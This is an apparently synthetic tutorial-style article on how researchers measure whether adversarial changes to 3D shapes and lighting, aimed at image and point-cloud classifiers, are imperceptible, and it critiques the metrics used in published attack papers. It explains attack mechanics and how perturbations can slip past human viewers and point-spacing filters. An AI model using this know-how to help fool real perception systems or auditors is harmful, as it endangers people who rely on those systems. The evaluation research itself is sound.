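# Measuring whether adversarial changes of shape and lighting are imperceptible

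## Changes of shape and light, and what it means for them to go unnoticed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake, while the input's true label stays the same. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace much of the interest in small perturbations to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Szegedy's group slightly changed the pixels of pictures that an image classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then labelled them wrongly, although the altered pictures typically look unchanged to a person. Most later work also altered pixels. An attacker in the physical world usually cannot do that, because it requires access to the image file or the camera, but can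 still reshape the object or change the light that falls on it.

Attacks of this kind date from about 2017. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 works on attacks that rely on 3D rendering, of which 15 altered surface colour and pattern, 7 altered shape and only 2 altered light. Papers in this area often call their changes imperceptible and support the claim with a number, such as the distance between the old surface and the new one. Even when that number is small, whether a person or a safety auditor examining the object would notice the change depends on who is looking and what they have to compare it with.

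### Pictures, surfaces and renderers

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel. A perturbation $\delta$ of the photograph is a list of the same length, and an L-p norm is a standard size for it:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$, the L-p norm is ordinary length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry counts for more, and the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. The L-0 "norm" counts the entries that changed. An L-p ball is the set of all changes whose L-p norm is at most some limit $\epsilon$.

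In the usual experiment the attacker receives a picture at random from a dataset and searches the ball for the change that does most harm:

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p<\epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its true label, and $L$ a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers. The ball is convenient because researchers can give every picture inside a small enough ball the label of the picture at its centre without looking at it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the ball meant it as a toy problem whose solutions might carry over to harder ones.

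Shape and light need a different description. A mesh is a surface described by vertices joined into triangles. Each triangle has a surface normal, the unit vector at right angles to it, and the normal governs shading. For a matt surface the brightness at a point is

$$R = \rho \int u(\omega)\,\max(\omega\cdot n,\,0)\,d\omega$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects, $u(\omega)$ the light arriving from direction $\omega$, and $n$ the normal. A patch that faces the lamp is bright, and a patch at 60 degrees to it gets half as much light.

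Moving a vertex changes a picture mostly by tilting the triangles around it. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao et al., 2018) gives the exact derivative, which shows that pushing one corner of a triangle outward by $d$ tilts the triangle by about $d/h$ radians, where $h$ is the distance from that corner to the opposite edge. Pushing a corner by 1 mm in a triangle 1 cm high turns the normal by about 6 degrees. A push of 0.1 mm does the same in a triangle 1 mm high. Fine meshes therefore let an attacker change the shading a good deal while hardly moving the surface, and attackers refine their meshes first. Liu and colleagues, for example, raised theirs to more than 10,000 vertices. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang et al., 2018) maps where its attack moved vertices. The largest moves were near edges and other sharply curved regions close to the camera, where a shift changes the normals most.

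A differentiable renderer is a program that draws an image from a 3D scene and computes how each pixel responds to shape and light. It lets an attacker work backwards from a wrong label. The attacker renders the object, asks how the classifier's output would change with each pixel, then how each pixel would change with each normal, then how each normal would change with each vertex, and multiplies the three together:

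$$\frac{dC}{dV} = \frac{dC}{dI}\cdot\frac{dI}{dN}\cdot\frac{dN}{dV}$$

$V$ holds the vertex positions, $N$ the normals, $I$ the image and $C$ a cost that falls as the classifier's error grows. The attacker moves each vertex a small step in the direction that lowers $C$, then renders the object again and repeats. The chain of derivatives is shorter for light. Liu and colleagues described the light by spherical harmonic coefficients and adjusted those directly. These coefficients express light from all directions as a sum of smooth patterns, from coarse to fine. Liu and colleagues report that an attack normally took fewer than ten steps.

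Their renderer is fast because it assumes matt surfaces and distant lights, and omits cast shadows and light that bounces between surfaces. This affects measurement as well as the attack, since a dent that is invisible in such an image may cast a shadow in a room. Xiao and colleagues used a similarly simple renderer, then redrew their altered shapes in Mitsuba, a slower renderer that models light much more fully. The attack worked almost every time in the first renderer, but about 60% of the shapes were still misclassified in Mitsuba. Newer tools are meant to close this gap, including *UNDREAM* (2025), a framework that joins differentiable rendering to the photorealistic simulator Unreal Engine.

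Some models take a point cloud as input instead of an image. A point cloud is a set of 3D points sampled from a surface or returned by a scanner, and the attacker shifts the points' coordinates. The earliest attacks on these models copied pixel attacks directly. *PWAVEP* (2026) describes them as highly successful but says they left conspicuous stray points floating off the surface. Later methods moved points along the surface, or hid the changes where the shape was already complicated.

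### Why pixel norms mislead

Suppose a lamp moves 5 degrees around an object, towards a patch that faced 60 degrees away from it. The patch becomes about 15% brighter. If its pixel value was 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, and pixel values are proportional to brightness, it is now 115. Most of that side of the object also brightens, the far side dims, and almost no pixel on the object keeps its value, yet few people would remark on the change. Adding a thin spike to the object's outline instead would change only a couple of dozen pixels, from the colour of the background to the colour of the object.

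We can compare how the norms treat a very slight change of light and a spike in a picture 299 pixels wide and high, which contains 268,203 numbers. Suppose the change of light shifts every number by 2, and the spike changes 20 pixels by 100 in each colour.

| Size of the change | Slight change of light | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| L-0 (numbers changed) | 268,203 | 60 |
| L-1 (sum of changes) | 536,406 | 6,000 |
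| L-2 | about 1,036 | about 775 |
| L-infinity (largest change) | 2 | 100 |

An L-2 limit of 800 would allow the spike and rule out the lighting change. L-infinity correctly ranks the spike as the larger change, but a limit of 8, for example, would rule out the 5-degree swing of the lamp and allow a speckle of coloured noise over the whole picture.

The same thing happens with other harmless changes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is subtle to a person but large in any L-p norm for most images. They argue that a larger $\epsilon$ doesn't help, because at any given distance from the original, some pictures look plainly different and others take a long time to tell apart from it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes the opposite failure, in which removing a few important edges is a tiny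 change in the norm but a large one to a viewer.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested the idea on people, 42 of whom passed their attention checks. Participants strengthened a change to a picture until they could just tell it from the original. For a picture of a macaw, the median L-2 size at that point was about 4,402 for a change that moved every pixel value by the same amount towards mid-grey. It was about 1,049 for noise in the direction that a standard attack had computed, so no single L-2 limit fits both. The uniform change is more like a change of light than the noise is, so a limit tuned on noise would probably be far too strict for lighting, though nobody in that study judged a relit object.

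Researchers had mostly not checked whether pixel norms match human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks by these norms. Of those 27, a fifth assumed the match without evidence, half used the norms because earlier papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

### Limiting the scene instead of the picture

Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the limit should apply to the scene, because pixels record light that has interacted with a physical scene. They replace the ball around a picture with a ball around its physical parameters, the lighting coefficients and the vertex positions. Every point in that ball is a scene that can be rendered, so the resulting picture has correct shading, within the renderer's assumptions. An attacker can then make much larger changes without producing an image that looks broken. The classifier labelled their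 relit T-shirt a miniskirt, and it labelled one altered jaguar a cat from one viewpoint and a dog from another.

Their main comparison matches attacks by the size of their pixel changes. At an L-infinity change of about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least one colour value has changed by about four-fifths of the range from black to white. The pixel attack ruins the picture at that size, but the relit and reshaped objects, which Liu and colleagues call "more realistic", still look like photographs of objects. They show the same comparison at 0.12 and 0.53.

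The exhibit does show that a pixel norm is a bad measure of realism, but it is weaker evidence for the alternative. L-infinity measures only the largest change to any pixel, so a pixel attack with a budget of 0.82 may change every pixel by that much, while a reshaped object may reach 0.82 only in a few places, such as where its outline has moved across a bright background. In that case, equal L-infinity does not make the comparison fair. The researchers judged their own pictures "more realistic" without asking a panel of viewers. A realistic change can also still be noticeable. Xiao and colleagues, working on the same problem at the same time, objected that the lighting change in Liu's pictures is visible, and claimed that their own shape changes were almost unnoticeable.

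Liu and colleagues have better evidence that the parameters correspond to something real. They trained an image classifier on a standard dataset plus 100 rendered images under adversarial light, then tested it on 500 laboratory photographs of oranges lit by a projector. Accuracy was 65.8%, against 40.4% when the extra images had random lighting and 4.6% with no extra images. The test covered only one kind of fruit in one laboratory, and Liu's group call it preliminary, but training on simulated light did improve accuracy under real light. The test could not measure whether anyone would notice that light.

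Abandoning the pixel norm also does not by itself make a change hard to notice. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) reviews attacks that shift a picture's colours without any norm limit and judges the results unrealistic and easy to notice. *Light as Deception* (2025), which proposes a relighting attack on models that link pictures to text, makes a similar criticism of earlier lighting and colour attacks. Both papers present rival methods, which is a reason for harsh criticism, but the point does not depend on their judgement. A lighting coefficient of 0.1 or a vertex displacement of 0.002 (the limits Liu and colleagues used in one comparison) has no built-in relation to what people can see.

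### Limits and penalties

There are two ways to keep a perturbation small, and they support different statements afterwards. With a hard limit the attacker chooses a distance $D$ and a number $\epsilon$, and discards or pulls back anything beyond it:

$$\text{maximise } L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(x', x) \le \epsilon$$

The same guarantee then applies to every altered object. The attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that make the model err as intended, is not fixed in advance.

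With a penalty the attacker adds the distance to the objective and lets the two trade off. Xiao and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{perceptual}$$

where the first term falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label that the attacker wants, and the second grows when neighbouring vertices move differently. The weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. They search for it separately in each attack, in five rounds of 1,000 steps. Pixel attacks divide along the same line, as *Demiguise Attack* notes: the early L-BFGS attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack put the norm in the objective, and the fast gradient method and its descendants use it as a constraint.

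The penalised and limited problems are closely related. If $x'$ is the best solution of the penalised problem, no candidate with an equal or smaller distance can have a better attack term, because that candidate would then be a better solution. So $x'$ also solves the limited problem with $\epsilon$ set to the distance of $x'$. However, this $\epsilon$ is known only after the penalised problem is solved, and it differs from one object to the next.

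In Xiao's tests against one classifier, DenseNet, the shape attack succeeded 100% of the time whether the target was the easiest wrong label or the hardest. The average penalty was $8.4\times10^{-5}$ for the easiest and $3.0\times10^{-4}$ for the hardest, about three and a half times as much, so the harder target led to larger changes instead of more failures. A reader can't tell from a 100% success rate and an average distance how much the worst object changed, and that object is the one somebody is likely to notice. A penalty also limits only the changes it measures, and Xiao's adds nothing when a whole region of vertices shifts together by a large amount.

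### Which attackers need to hide

All of this assumes that an attacker wants to go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues asked when that is true, and sorted attackers by what they may submit. Some attackers are given a starting input and must make changes that no one can detect, which Gilmer and colleagues call an indistinguishable perturbation. Others may change the input in any way that preserves its content. Others may submit any input that looks real to a person, any input that carries a required payload, or any input at all.

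They then looked for real cases of each. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past a copyright filter while keeping the match watchable, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with odd cropping. A spammer needs the advertisement to reach its recipients. A person on a banned list who wants to get past a face-recognition camera with guards nearby has to look like somebody with an ordinary uncovered face. The guards do not know the banned faces, so it does not matter whether the person resembles any starting picture. A thief unlocking a stolen phone has nobody watching. They found no compelling example for indistinguishable perturbations.

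The stop sign is a popular but weak motivating example for physical attacks, because an attacker who wants cars to run a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

This is a strong argument against requiring attacks to be invisible, but a weaker one against measuring whether they are. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack may be easier for the attacker to deny or may go undiscovered for longer. A reshaped part in a warehouse or a lamp in a car park would seem to benefit in these ways. Goodfellow, one of the paper's writers, adds in a footnote that research on small perturbations can be worthwhile as basic science, whatever its use in security. The designers of a shape or lighting attack should therefore name the person it has to get past. Gilmer and colleagues observe that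 even telling two pictures apart depends on how long the observer has and whether they are motivated to find a difference.

### Four claims behind one word

The word "imperceptible" covers at least four claims in this literature, and they call for different evidence.

| Claim | What the observer has | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| People still recognise the object | The altered object only | A recognition test, in which people name the object |
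| People see no difference beside the original | Both versions | A detection test with the original on show |
| People without the original see nothing odd | The altered object only, perhaps among ordinary ones | A test in which people sort altered items from unaltered ones, without the matching originals |
| An inspector with instruments finds nothing | Scans, filters, design files, time | Trials with those instruments, against an attacker who knows about them |

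If people cannot tell the altered object from the original side by side, they will also recognise it, and it will look no odder than the original did. But an object can be recognisable or look ordinary and still be visibly different from the original. Everyone recognises a chair covered in small bumps as a chair, even though they can see the bumps. A parked car in a sunset glow looks ordinary, but very different from the same car at noon.

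Xiao and colleagues tested whether people could still recognise their altered objects, but not whether people noticed the alterations. They showed 49 people pictures of the objects for two seconds each and asked them to choose between the true label and the label that the attack had aimed for. People chose correctly in 99.29% of 3,820 answers. This is good evidence that the shapes kept their identity, without which they would hardly count as adversarial examples. It does not establish the paper's further claim that the perturbations are "negligible to human perception", because someone could correctly choose "aeroplane" over "bicycle" whether or not they noticed a dent in the tail fin.

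Papers on lighting attacks tend to assume that viewers have no original to compare against. *Light as Deception* cites Gilmer and colleagues for the view that an altered image can remain inconspicuous without a strict limit on the change, because nobody has the clean version to compare it with. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) calls light-based attacks stealthy because light is everywhere and often passes for a natural effect. This is plausible, but a laser spot and a slow change of daylight are both light, and only a test on people who have not seen the original can show which one passes. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes its images as "indistinguishable from real-world illumination conditions", which sounds like the result of a side-by-side comparison but is a claim about looking natural. Sen and colleagues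 acknowledge a corresponding limitation in their own study, where participants could always return to the original, which a real inspector may not have.

The gap between what is measured and what is claimed is wider for point clouds. *Less Is More* (2025) reports a set of geometric distances and success rates of up to 100%, and concludes that its attack balances strength and "imperceptibility". *Topo-ADV* (2026) infers "high perceptual plausibility" from a low score for unevenness in the spacing of points, on the grounds that people are sensitive to irregular density on surfaces. That may be true, but a point cloud has no appearance until someone chooses a dot size and viewing angle and draws it, and the spacing score is the same for every drawing. In many deployments nobody draws the point cloud, and only a program processes it.

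That program may be the relevant detector. A filter that measures each point's distance to its neighbours, or an inspector who compares a scan of a part with its design file, can catch changes far too small for the eye to see. Either can also miss changes that a passer-by would see at once, as a shape scan does when only the lamp has moved. Results depend on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender who already has samples of an attack can learn to recognise them statistically, whereas an attacker who knows the detector can design around it. They note that Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors this way. A perturbation that gets past a filter the attacker never considered has passed a fairly easy test, and one that a filter catches may need only a small adjustment to get past it.

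## Measuring how far a surface has moved

The distance between an old surface and a new one depends on the scale of the object. Researchers usually rescale each object to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and represent it by 1,024 points, as Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) did in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, an early study of attacks on models that take points as input. On that scale, a distance of 0.01 is half a millimetre on a mug that fits inside a ball of radius 5 cm, and 2 cm on a car that fits inside a ball of radius 2 m. A change within the same limit can therefore be invisible on one object and an obvious dent on another.

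### Limits on each point

The simplest measure follows each point from its old place to its new one. Let $p_i$ be the original position of the $i$-th point or mesh vertex and $p'_i$ its altered position. A per-vertex limit requires

$$\max_i \|p'_i - p_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

To check that no point has moved farther than $\epsilon$, one computes the distance between each point's old and new positions and compares the largest distance with $\epsilon$. To enforce this limit, the attack program shortens any displacement longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$ after each step.

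Papers often set generous limits. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, use 0.18 and 0.45, and add a Chamfer penalty because they say such a limit cannot guarantee imperceptibility by itself. *Topo-ADV* uses 0.55, more than a quarter of the diameter of an object of radius 1. Increasing that limit to 1.0 raised the success rate from 99.86% to 99.95% and hardly changed the scores for curvature and point spacing. Something other than the limit, presumably the penalties in the objective, was keeping the perturbation small.

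Xiang and colleagues instead take a single L-2 norm over all the displacements. Their attack that shifts points had an average norm of 0.3032, which would mean a shift of about 0.0095 per point if all 1,024 points had moved equally. But their supplement plots the individual displacements, and about 80% of the points moved less than 0.005. The remaining fifth must have moved about 0.02 each to produce that norm, so the points that a viewer might notice moved about twice as far as the 0.0095 calculated from it.

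Both measures can be computed only if we know which new point corresponds to which old one. That pairing is lost when an attacker adds points or someone scans the object again.

### Chamfer distance

The Chamfer distance replaces the missing pairing with nearest neighbours. *3D Shape Generation* (2025), a survey, traces it to work from 1978 on comparing outlines and edge maps in images. For an original set $P$ and an altered set $P'$, the usual modern form is

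$$CD(P',P) = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{p'\in P'} \min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} \min_{p'\in P'}\|p-p'\|_2^2$$

The Chamfer distance is the mean squared distance from each altered point to its nearest original point, plus the mean squared distance from each original point to its nearest altered point.

Comparing every pair of points between two clouds of 1,024 points each takes about a million distance calculations, which is easy for a computer. Larger clouds need an index that skips distant points, or an estimate from a random subset. *A Near-Linear Time Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* (2023) reports that uniform random subsets give poor estimates when the nearest-neighbour distances vary a lot. An object with one displaced point is an extreme case, because a random tenth of its points will leave out that point nine times in ten.

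If 1,024 points lie about 0.1 apart on a sphere of radius 1, moving one of them straight out by 0.2 gives a Chamfer distance of about $5\times10^{-5}$. The moved point's nearest original point is its own old position, 0.2 away, which contributes $0.2^2/1024 \approx 3.9\times10^{-5}$. In the other direction, the old position's nearest altered point is a neighbour 0.1 away, which contributes $0.1^2/1024 \approx 1.0\times10^{-5}$. All the other distances are zero.

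If the surface has no spike but swells, with every point moving outward by 0.01, each direction contributes $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ and the total is $2\times10^{-4}$. The Chamfer distance for the spike is about a quarter of this, and even four spikes, well apart, would score slightly less than the swelling. On the mug, the spike is a thorn a centimetre long, while the swelling makes the mug 1% larger.

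Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, added a Hausdorff term to their attack because of this insensitivity to a few outliers. Researchers who reconstruct shapes have the opposite complaint. Bruns and Jensfelt (2022), in *On the Evaluation of RGB-D-based Categorical Pose and Shape Estimation*, repeat the criticism that outliers affect the Chamfer distance too much. Both can be right because the outliers may lie at very different distances. A faulty reconstruction may leave stray points far from the object, and a single point 5 radii away adds about 0.024 to the average, over a hundred times the swelling's score. An attacker's stray points are much closer to the surface, so they barely change the average.

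Bruns and Jensfelt recommend the F-score, which combines the share of reconstructed points within a threshold distance of the true shape with the share of true points within that distance of the reconstruction. A point just beyond the threshold lowers the score as much as one far beyond it. This suits their purpose but is a drawback for an auditor, because one bad point in 1,024 lowers the score by about 0.1% however far it sticks out.

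### One name, several formulas

Papers also use the same name for different formulas. Xiang and colleagues measure only from the altered points to the original ones. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) also measures one way but does not square the distances. *Topo-ADV* adds the unsquared distances in both directions, and Bruns and Jensfelt halve that sum. *Active 3D Shape Reconstruction from Vision and Touch* (2021) adds up the squared distances without dividing by the number of points. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026) takes the square root of a one-way average to make the result easier to interpret.

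Each of these formulas gives a different number for the same spike and the same swelling:

| Formula | Used by | One point out by 0.2 | Every point out by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way, squared, averaged | Xiang and colleagues | 0.000039 | 0.0001 |
| Both ways, squared, averaged | Wen and colleagues | 0.000049 | 0.0002 |
| One way, unsquared, averaged | Liu, Yu and Su | 0.00020 | 0.01 |
| Both ways, unsquared, averaged | *Topo-ADV* | 0.00029 | 0.02 |
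| Both ways, unsquared, averaged, halved | Bruns and Jensfelt | 0.00015 | 0.01 |
| One way, root of the squared average | *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* | 0.0063 | 0.01 |
| Both ways, squared, summed | *Active 3D Shape Reconstruction from Vision and Touch* | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The swelling scores from 0.0001 to 0.2 depending on the formula, and the summed version also grows with the number of points, reaching 6 for a cloud of 30,000. All seven formulas rank the spike as the smaller change. Squaring narrows the gap because it gives large distances more weight. *SAFT* (2025), a paper on reconstructing cloth from video, reports both squared and unsquared versions because comparing them helps to identify outliers.

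Squaring also means that a whole move can score more than the sum of its steps, which a true distance does not allow. If a surface moves out by 0.01 and then by another 0.01, each step scores 0.0002, but the whole move scores 0.0008. The limits on each stage of an attack therefore can't be added to give a limit on the whole attack. The unsquared version can fail in the same way for some sets of points. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues call their measure a "Chamfer measurement" instead of a distance.

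The measured distance also depends on the scale of the objects. Fitting them into a ball of diameter 1 instead of radius 1 halves unsquared distances and divides squared ones by four, even though the attack is the same.

These differences matter when a paper compares its figures with another paper's. *Topo-ADV* reports a Chamfer distance of 0.0024 for its own attack and 0.32 for the attack by Pang and colleagues, and presents this as a large gain. It also gives Pang's attack a Hausdorff distance of 0.36 and an L-2 size of 0.22. Those two figures cannot be on the same scale, because no point can move further than the L-2 size of the whole perturbation. Perhaps the L-2 figure is an average per point, or someone dropped a power of ten when copying a table. Whatever the cause, the comparison cannot support a claim of 130-fold improvement.

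A mesh also requires a choice between measuring at the vertices and measuring at points sampled from the surface. Vertices are denser where a designer modelled fine detail, so an average over vertices gives that detail extra weight and ignores the middle of a large flat triangle. Sampling gives equal areas equal weight, but it can miss thin features. If the sphere's mesh has edges 0.01 long and an attacker pulls out one vertex by 0.2, the six triangles around it become a needle with an area of about 0.006, on a sphere with an area of 12.6. A random sample of 1,024 points would place an average of about 0.5 points on the needle and miss it completely about 60% of the time.

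### Hausdorff distance

The Hausdorff distance keeps the largest nearest-point distance instead of averaging. Xiang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both use the squared form from the altered points to the original ones:

$$H(P',P) = \max_{p'\in P'}\,\min_{p\in P}\|p'-p\|_2^2$$

Like the Chamfer distance, this measure finds the nearest original point to each altered point, but it then takes the maximum of the squared distances. The spike now scores 0.04 and the swelling 0.0001, so the spike's score is 400 times as large, reversing the order under the Chamfer distance. Without squaring, the scores are 0.2 and 0.01.

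Xiang and colleagues compared the two measures as penalties in an attack that adds points near an object to fool PointNet, a widely used point-cloud classifier. Both versions succeeded every time. In the supplement, they explain that they kept the Hausdorff penalty because the farthest added point was closer to the object, at a distance of 0.18 against 0.42 with the Chamfer penalty. On the mug, those distances are 9 mm and 2 cm. The Hausdorff version did place more points over 0.01 from the object, an average of 88 against 51. Its average penalty was also larger (0.0105 against 0.00027), but the two penalties are not comparable.

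The pattern follows from the formulas. A Hausdorff penalty depends only on the farthest point, so the attack can place many others at moderate distances without increasing it. The Chamfer penalty rises with every point that moves, so it favours moving only a few, and a large distance for one of them adds little after division by a thousand or more. Xiang and colleagues infer from pictures and these distances that fewer outliers make an attack less noticeable. They suggest combining the two penalties with weights to suit the attacker's goal.

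A one-way Hausdorff distance can also miss the loss of part of a shape. If an attacker slides the points at the tip of an aeroplane's wing inward until they coincide with other original points on the wing, the distance from altered to original is zero although the wingtip has gone. Measuring from original to altered would detect this, because the original points at the tip no longer have altered points nearby. Xiang and colleagues could safely leave that direction out because their attack kept all the original points. Wen and colleagues move points, but their two-way Chamfer term partly compensates for this.

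Changes to a shape can be noticeable even when they leave few outliers. HiT-ADV, an attack that *PWAVEP* describes as hiding its changes where the surface is complex and sharply curved, produces few outliers. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) still judges HiT-ADV's deformations visible, though this is a competing paper's judgment of a set of pictures.

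### Two samples of the same surface

So far each altered point has had a known original, so an untouched object scores zero. When the two sets of points are sampled separately, even an untouched object scores above zero because the points will not coincide. This happens, for example, when an auditor compares a scan of an object with points taken from its design file.

The size of this error is easy to work out. Scatter $n$ points at random over a surface of area $A$, and choose another spot on the surface. The chance that a given point lands within a small distance $r$ of the spot is about $\pi r^2/A$, the area of a disc divided by the area of the surface. The chance that all $n$ points miss the disc is

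$$\left(1-\frac{\pi r^2}{A}\right)^n \approx e^{-n\pi r^2/A}$$

This is an exponential distribution for the squared distance $r^2$, and its mean is

$$\frac{A}{\pi n}$$

This mean is the sampling floor, the average squared distance in each direction between two independent samples of the same surface. A sphere of radius 1 has area $4\pi$, so its floor is about $4/n$, or 0.004 for 1,024 points. The two directions together give about 0.008, which is 40 times the score of the swelling in the earlier example and 160 times the score of the spike. The floor is proportional to $1/n$, so reducing it to the swelling's 0.0002 takes 40,000 points. Without squaring, the average distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A/n}$, or 0.055 in each direction, and it falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Spreading the points evenly over the surface would only halve the squared floor.

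Bruns and Jensfelt compared two reconstructions of a mug without a handle, each of which wrongly added a different handle. The relative difference between the two Chamfer distances changed a great deal with the number of sampled points. They attributed this to sparse sampling, which accounted for most of the measured error, and they discourage further use of Chamfer distance for evaluation. The number of points sampled from the true shape was not reported for most of the methods they reviewed.

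Researchers have found several ways around the problem. *Active 3D Shape Reconstruction from Vision and Touch* samples 30,000 points per object and averages three runs, which would put the floor for a unit sphere at about 0.00013 in each direction. Averaging steadies the result but does not lower the floor. *ObjectCarver* (2024) addresses uneven density, which arises when stray floating pieces in a reconstruction take up some of the sampled points and leave the object thinly covered. Its method accepts a new point only if it lies at least a set distance from the points already chosen. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* projects points from one surface onto the other to restore the pairing, because the distances it measures are small enough for sampling to distort them.

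The Hausdorff distance has a floor too, set by the largest gap between the sampled points. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, derive the expected size of that gap. For a sphere of radius 1 it approaches $2\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ as $n$ grows, or about 0.16 for 1,024 points. If a point from a second sample lands in the middle of the gap, its nearest neighbour in the first sample is that far away. Two samples of an unchanged sphere can therefore have an unsquared Hausdorff distance close to the 0.2 produced by the spike.

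A Chamfer distance of 0.0001 in an attack paper therefore shows how far the attacker moved the points, but an auditor with a fresh scan and 1,024 points usually could not measure the change with these two metrics.

### Distance to the surface itself

Measuring to the original surface instead of to points on it removes the floor in one direction, because the surface has no gaps for a point to fall into. For an altered point $p'$ and an original surface $S$, the distance is

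$$d(p',S) = \min_{q\in S}\|p'-q\|_2$$

If $S$ is a mesh, take each triangle in turn, with corner $a$ and unit normal $n$, and drop $p'$ onto the triangle's plane:

$$q = p' - \big((p'-a)\cdot n\big)\,n$$

If $q$ falls outside the triangle, the closest point on the triangle's edge replaces it. The distance from $p'$ to the surface is then the smallest distance from $p'$ to $q$ over all the triangles. The average of these distances over all altered points corresponds to a one-way Chamfer distance, and the maximum to a one-way Hausdorff distance. *ObjectCarver* calls this kind of measure ideal but often prohibitively slow, which is why researchers usually use samples instead. Liu, Yu and Su speed it up with a search tree that rules out distant triangles.

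The two kinds of measure disagree most when points slide along the surface. If every point on the sphere slides by 0.03, the sphere keeps exactly the same shape and the distance to the surface is zero, but the two-way squared Chamfer distance is 0.0018, nine times its value for the swelling. Liu, Yu and Su limited each altered point to a distance of 0.05 from the original surface so that an attacker could shift points along it without using up the limit.

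There is a good argument for giving little weight to points sliding along a surface. Wen and colleagues point out that a point cloud has no texture or shading, and cite research in which people judge shape mostly from its contours. Sliding barely moves the contours. It also leaves a physical object unchanged, since only the sampled positions differ.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* that people notice moved points because they leave the surface, and that a larger displacement can go unnoticed if the points stay on it. Their method trains a neural network on noisy point clouds to give the direction back to the surface from any position in space. At each step, the attack computes the direction that most harms the classifier's performance, adds a pull towards the surface that grows with the distance the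 point has moved, and moves the point in the combined direction.

They tested the pull by removing it and by reversing it, so that it pushed points away from the surface. All three versions fooled PointNet every time:

| Version | Chamfer | Hausdorff | L-2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the surface | 0.000111 | 0.00358 | 0.366 |
| No pull | 0.000227 | 0.00524 | 0.719 |
| Push away from the surface | 0.000257 | 0.00537 | 0.821 |

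The pull clearly made the perturbation smaller, but this is weak evidence for the claim about whether people notice it. The L-2 size also fell by half, so the improvement could come from points moving less rather than staying on the surface. None of the scores directly measures distance to the surface, and nobody asked viewers whether they noticed the changes. The results are more favourable on another classifier, DGCNN, where the attack moved points slightly further than a rival did (L-2 size 0.619 against 0.552) but had a lower Chamfer distance (0.00019 against 0.00032).

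An L-2 size of 0.366 over 1,024 points means a typical displacement of about 0.011, so some points moved at least that far. The Hausdorff distance of 0.00358 is smaller, so it must be a squared distance, with a square root of about 0.06. On the mug, the farthest point in the best of the three versions would be 3 mm out of place.

Tang and colleagues also claim to be the first to say that attacks are noticeable because points leave the surface. But Liu, Yu and Su had already measured perturbations from the surface for much the same reason, and they say an earlier attack had projected points all the way back onto it. Wen and colleagues report that success rates fell when attackers adopted that constraint.

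How noticeable sliding is depends on what the observer looks at. Someone who sees the points drawn as dots may spot clumps and bare patches, but someone looking at the physical object sees no change because its shape is the same. Scanning the object again gives a new set of points, which Wen and colleagues warn could defeat an attack that only rearranges points. They therefore also designed a version that moves points along the surface normal, which changes the shape itself.

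Attackers therefore disagree about which direction to move points. *Topo-ADV* removes the part of each displacement along the normal, so points move only in the tangent plane. On a flat face they stay on the surface, but on a curved one they leave it. A point that moves 0.1 this way ends up 0.005 above a sphere of radius 1, and one that moves the full 0.55 allowed ends up 0.14 above it. In *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Liu and Hu (2021) instead move each point only along its normal, within a strict limit. They compare the effect to zooming slightly in or out, which is what the swelling does to the sphere.

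A viewer would miss the swelling without measuring it because neighbouring points moved together, although by Tang's argument it should be easy to notice, since every point has left the surface. If half of the points moved out by 0.01 and their neighbours moved in by 0.01, the distance to the surface and the Chamfer distance would be the same as for the swelling, but the surface between neighbours would tilt by about 11 degrees. Liu, Yu and Su's limit of 0.05 would allow a tilt of up to 45 degrees. They describe the point clouds from that attack as noisy, even though no point is more than 0.05 from the original surface.

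## Measuring whether the surface still looks smooth

How far a small displacement tilts a surface depends on how quickly the displacement varies from place to place. Suppose an attacker presses a ripple into a flat sheet, so that the height at position $x$ becomes

$$z = a\sin\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda}\right)$$

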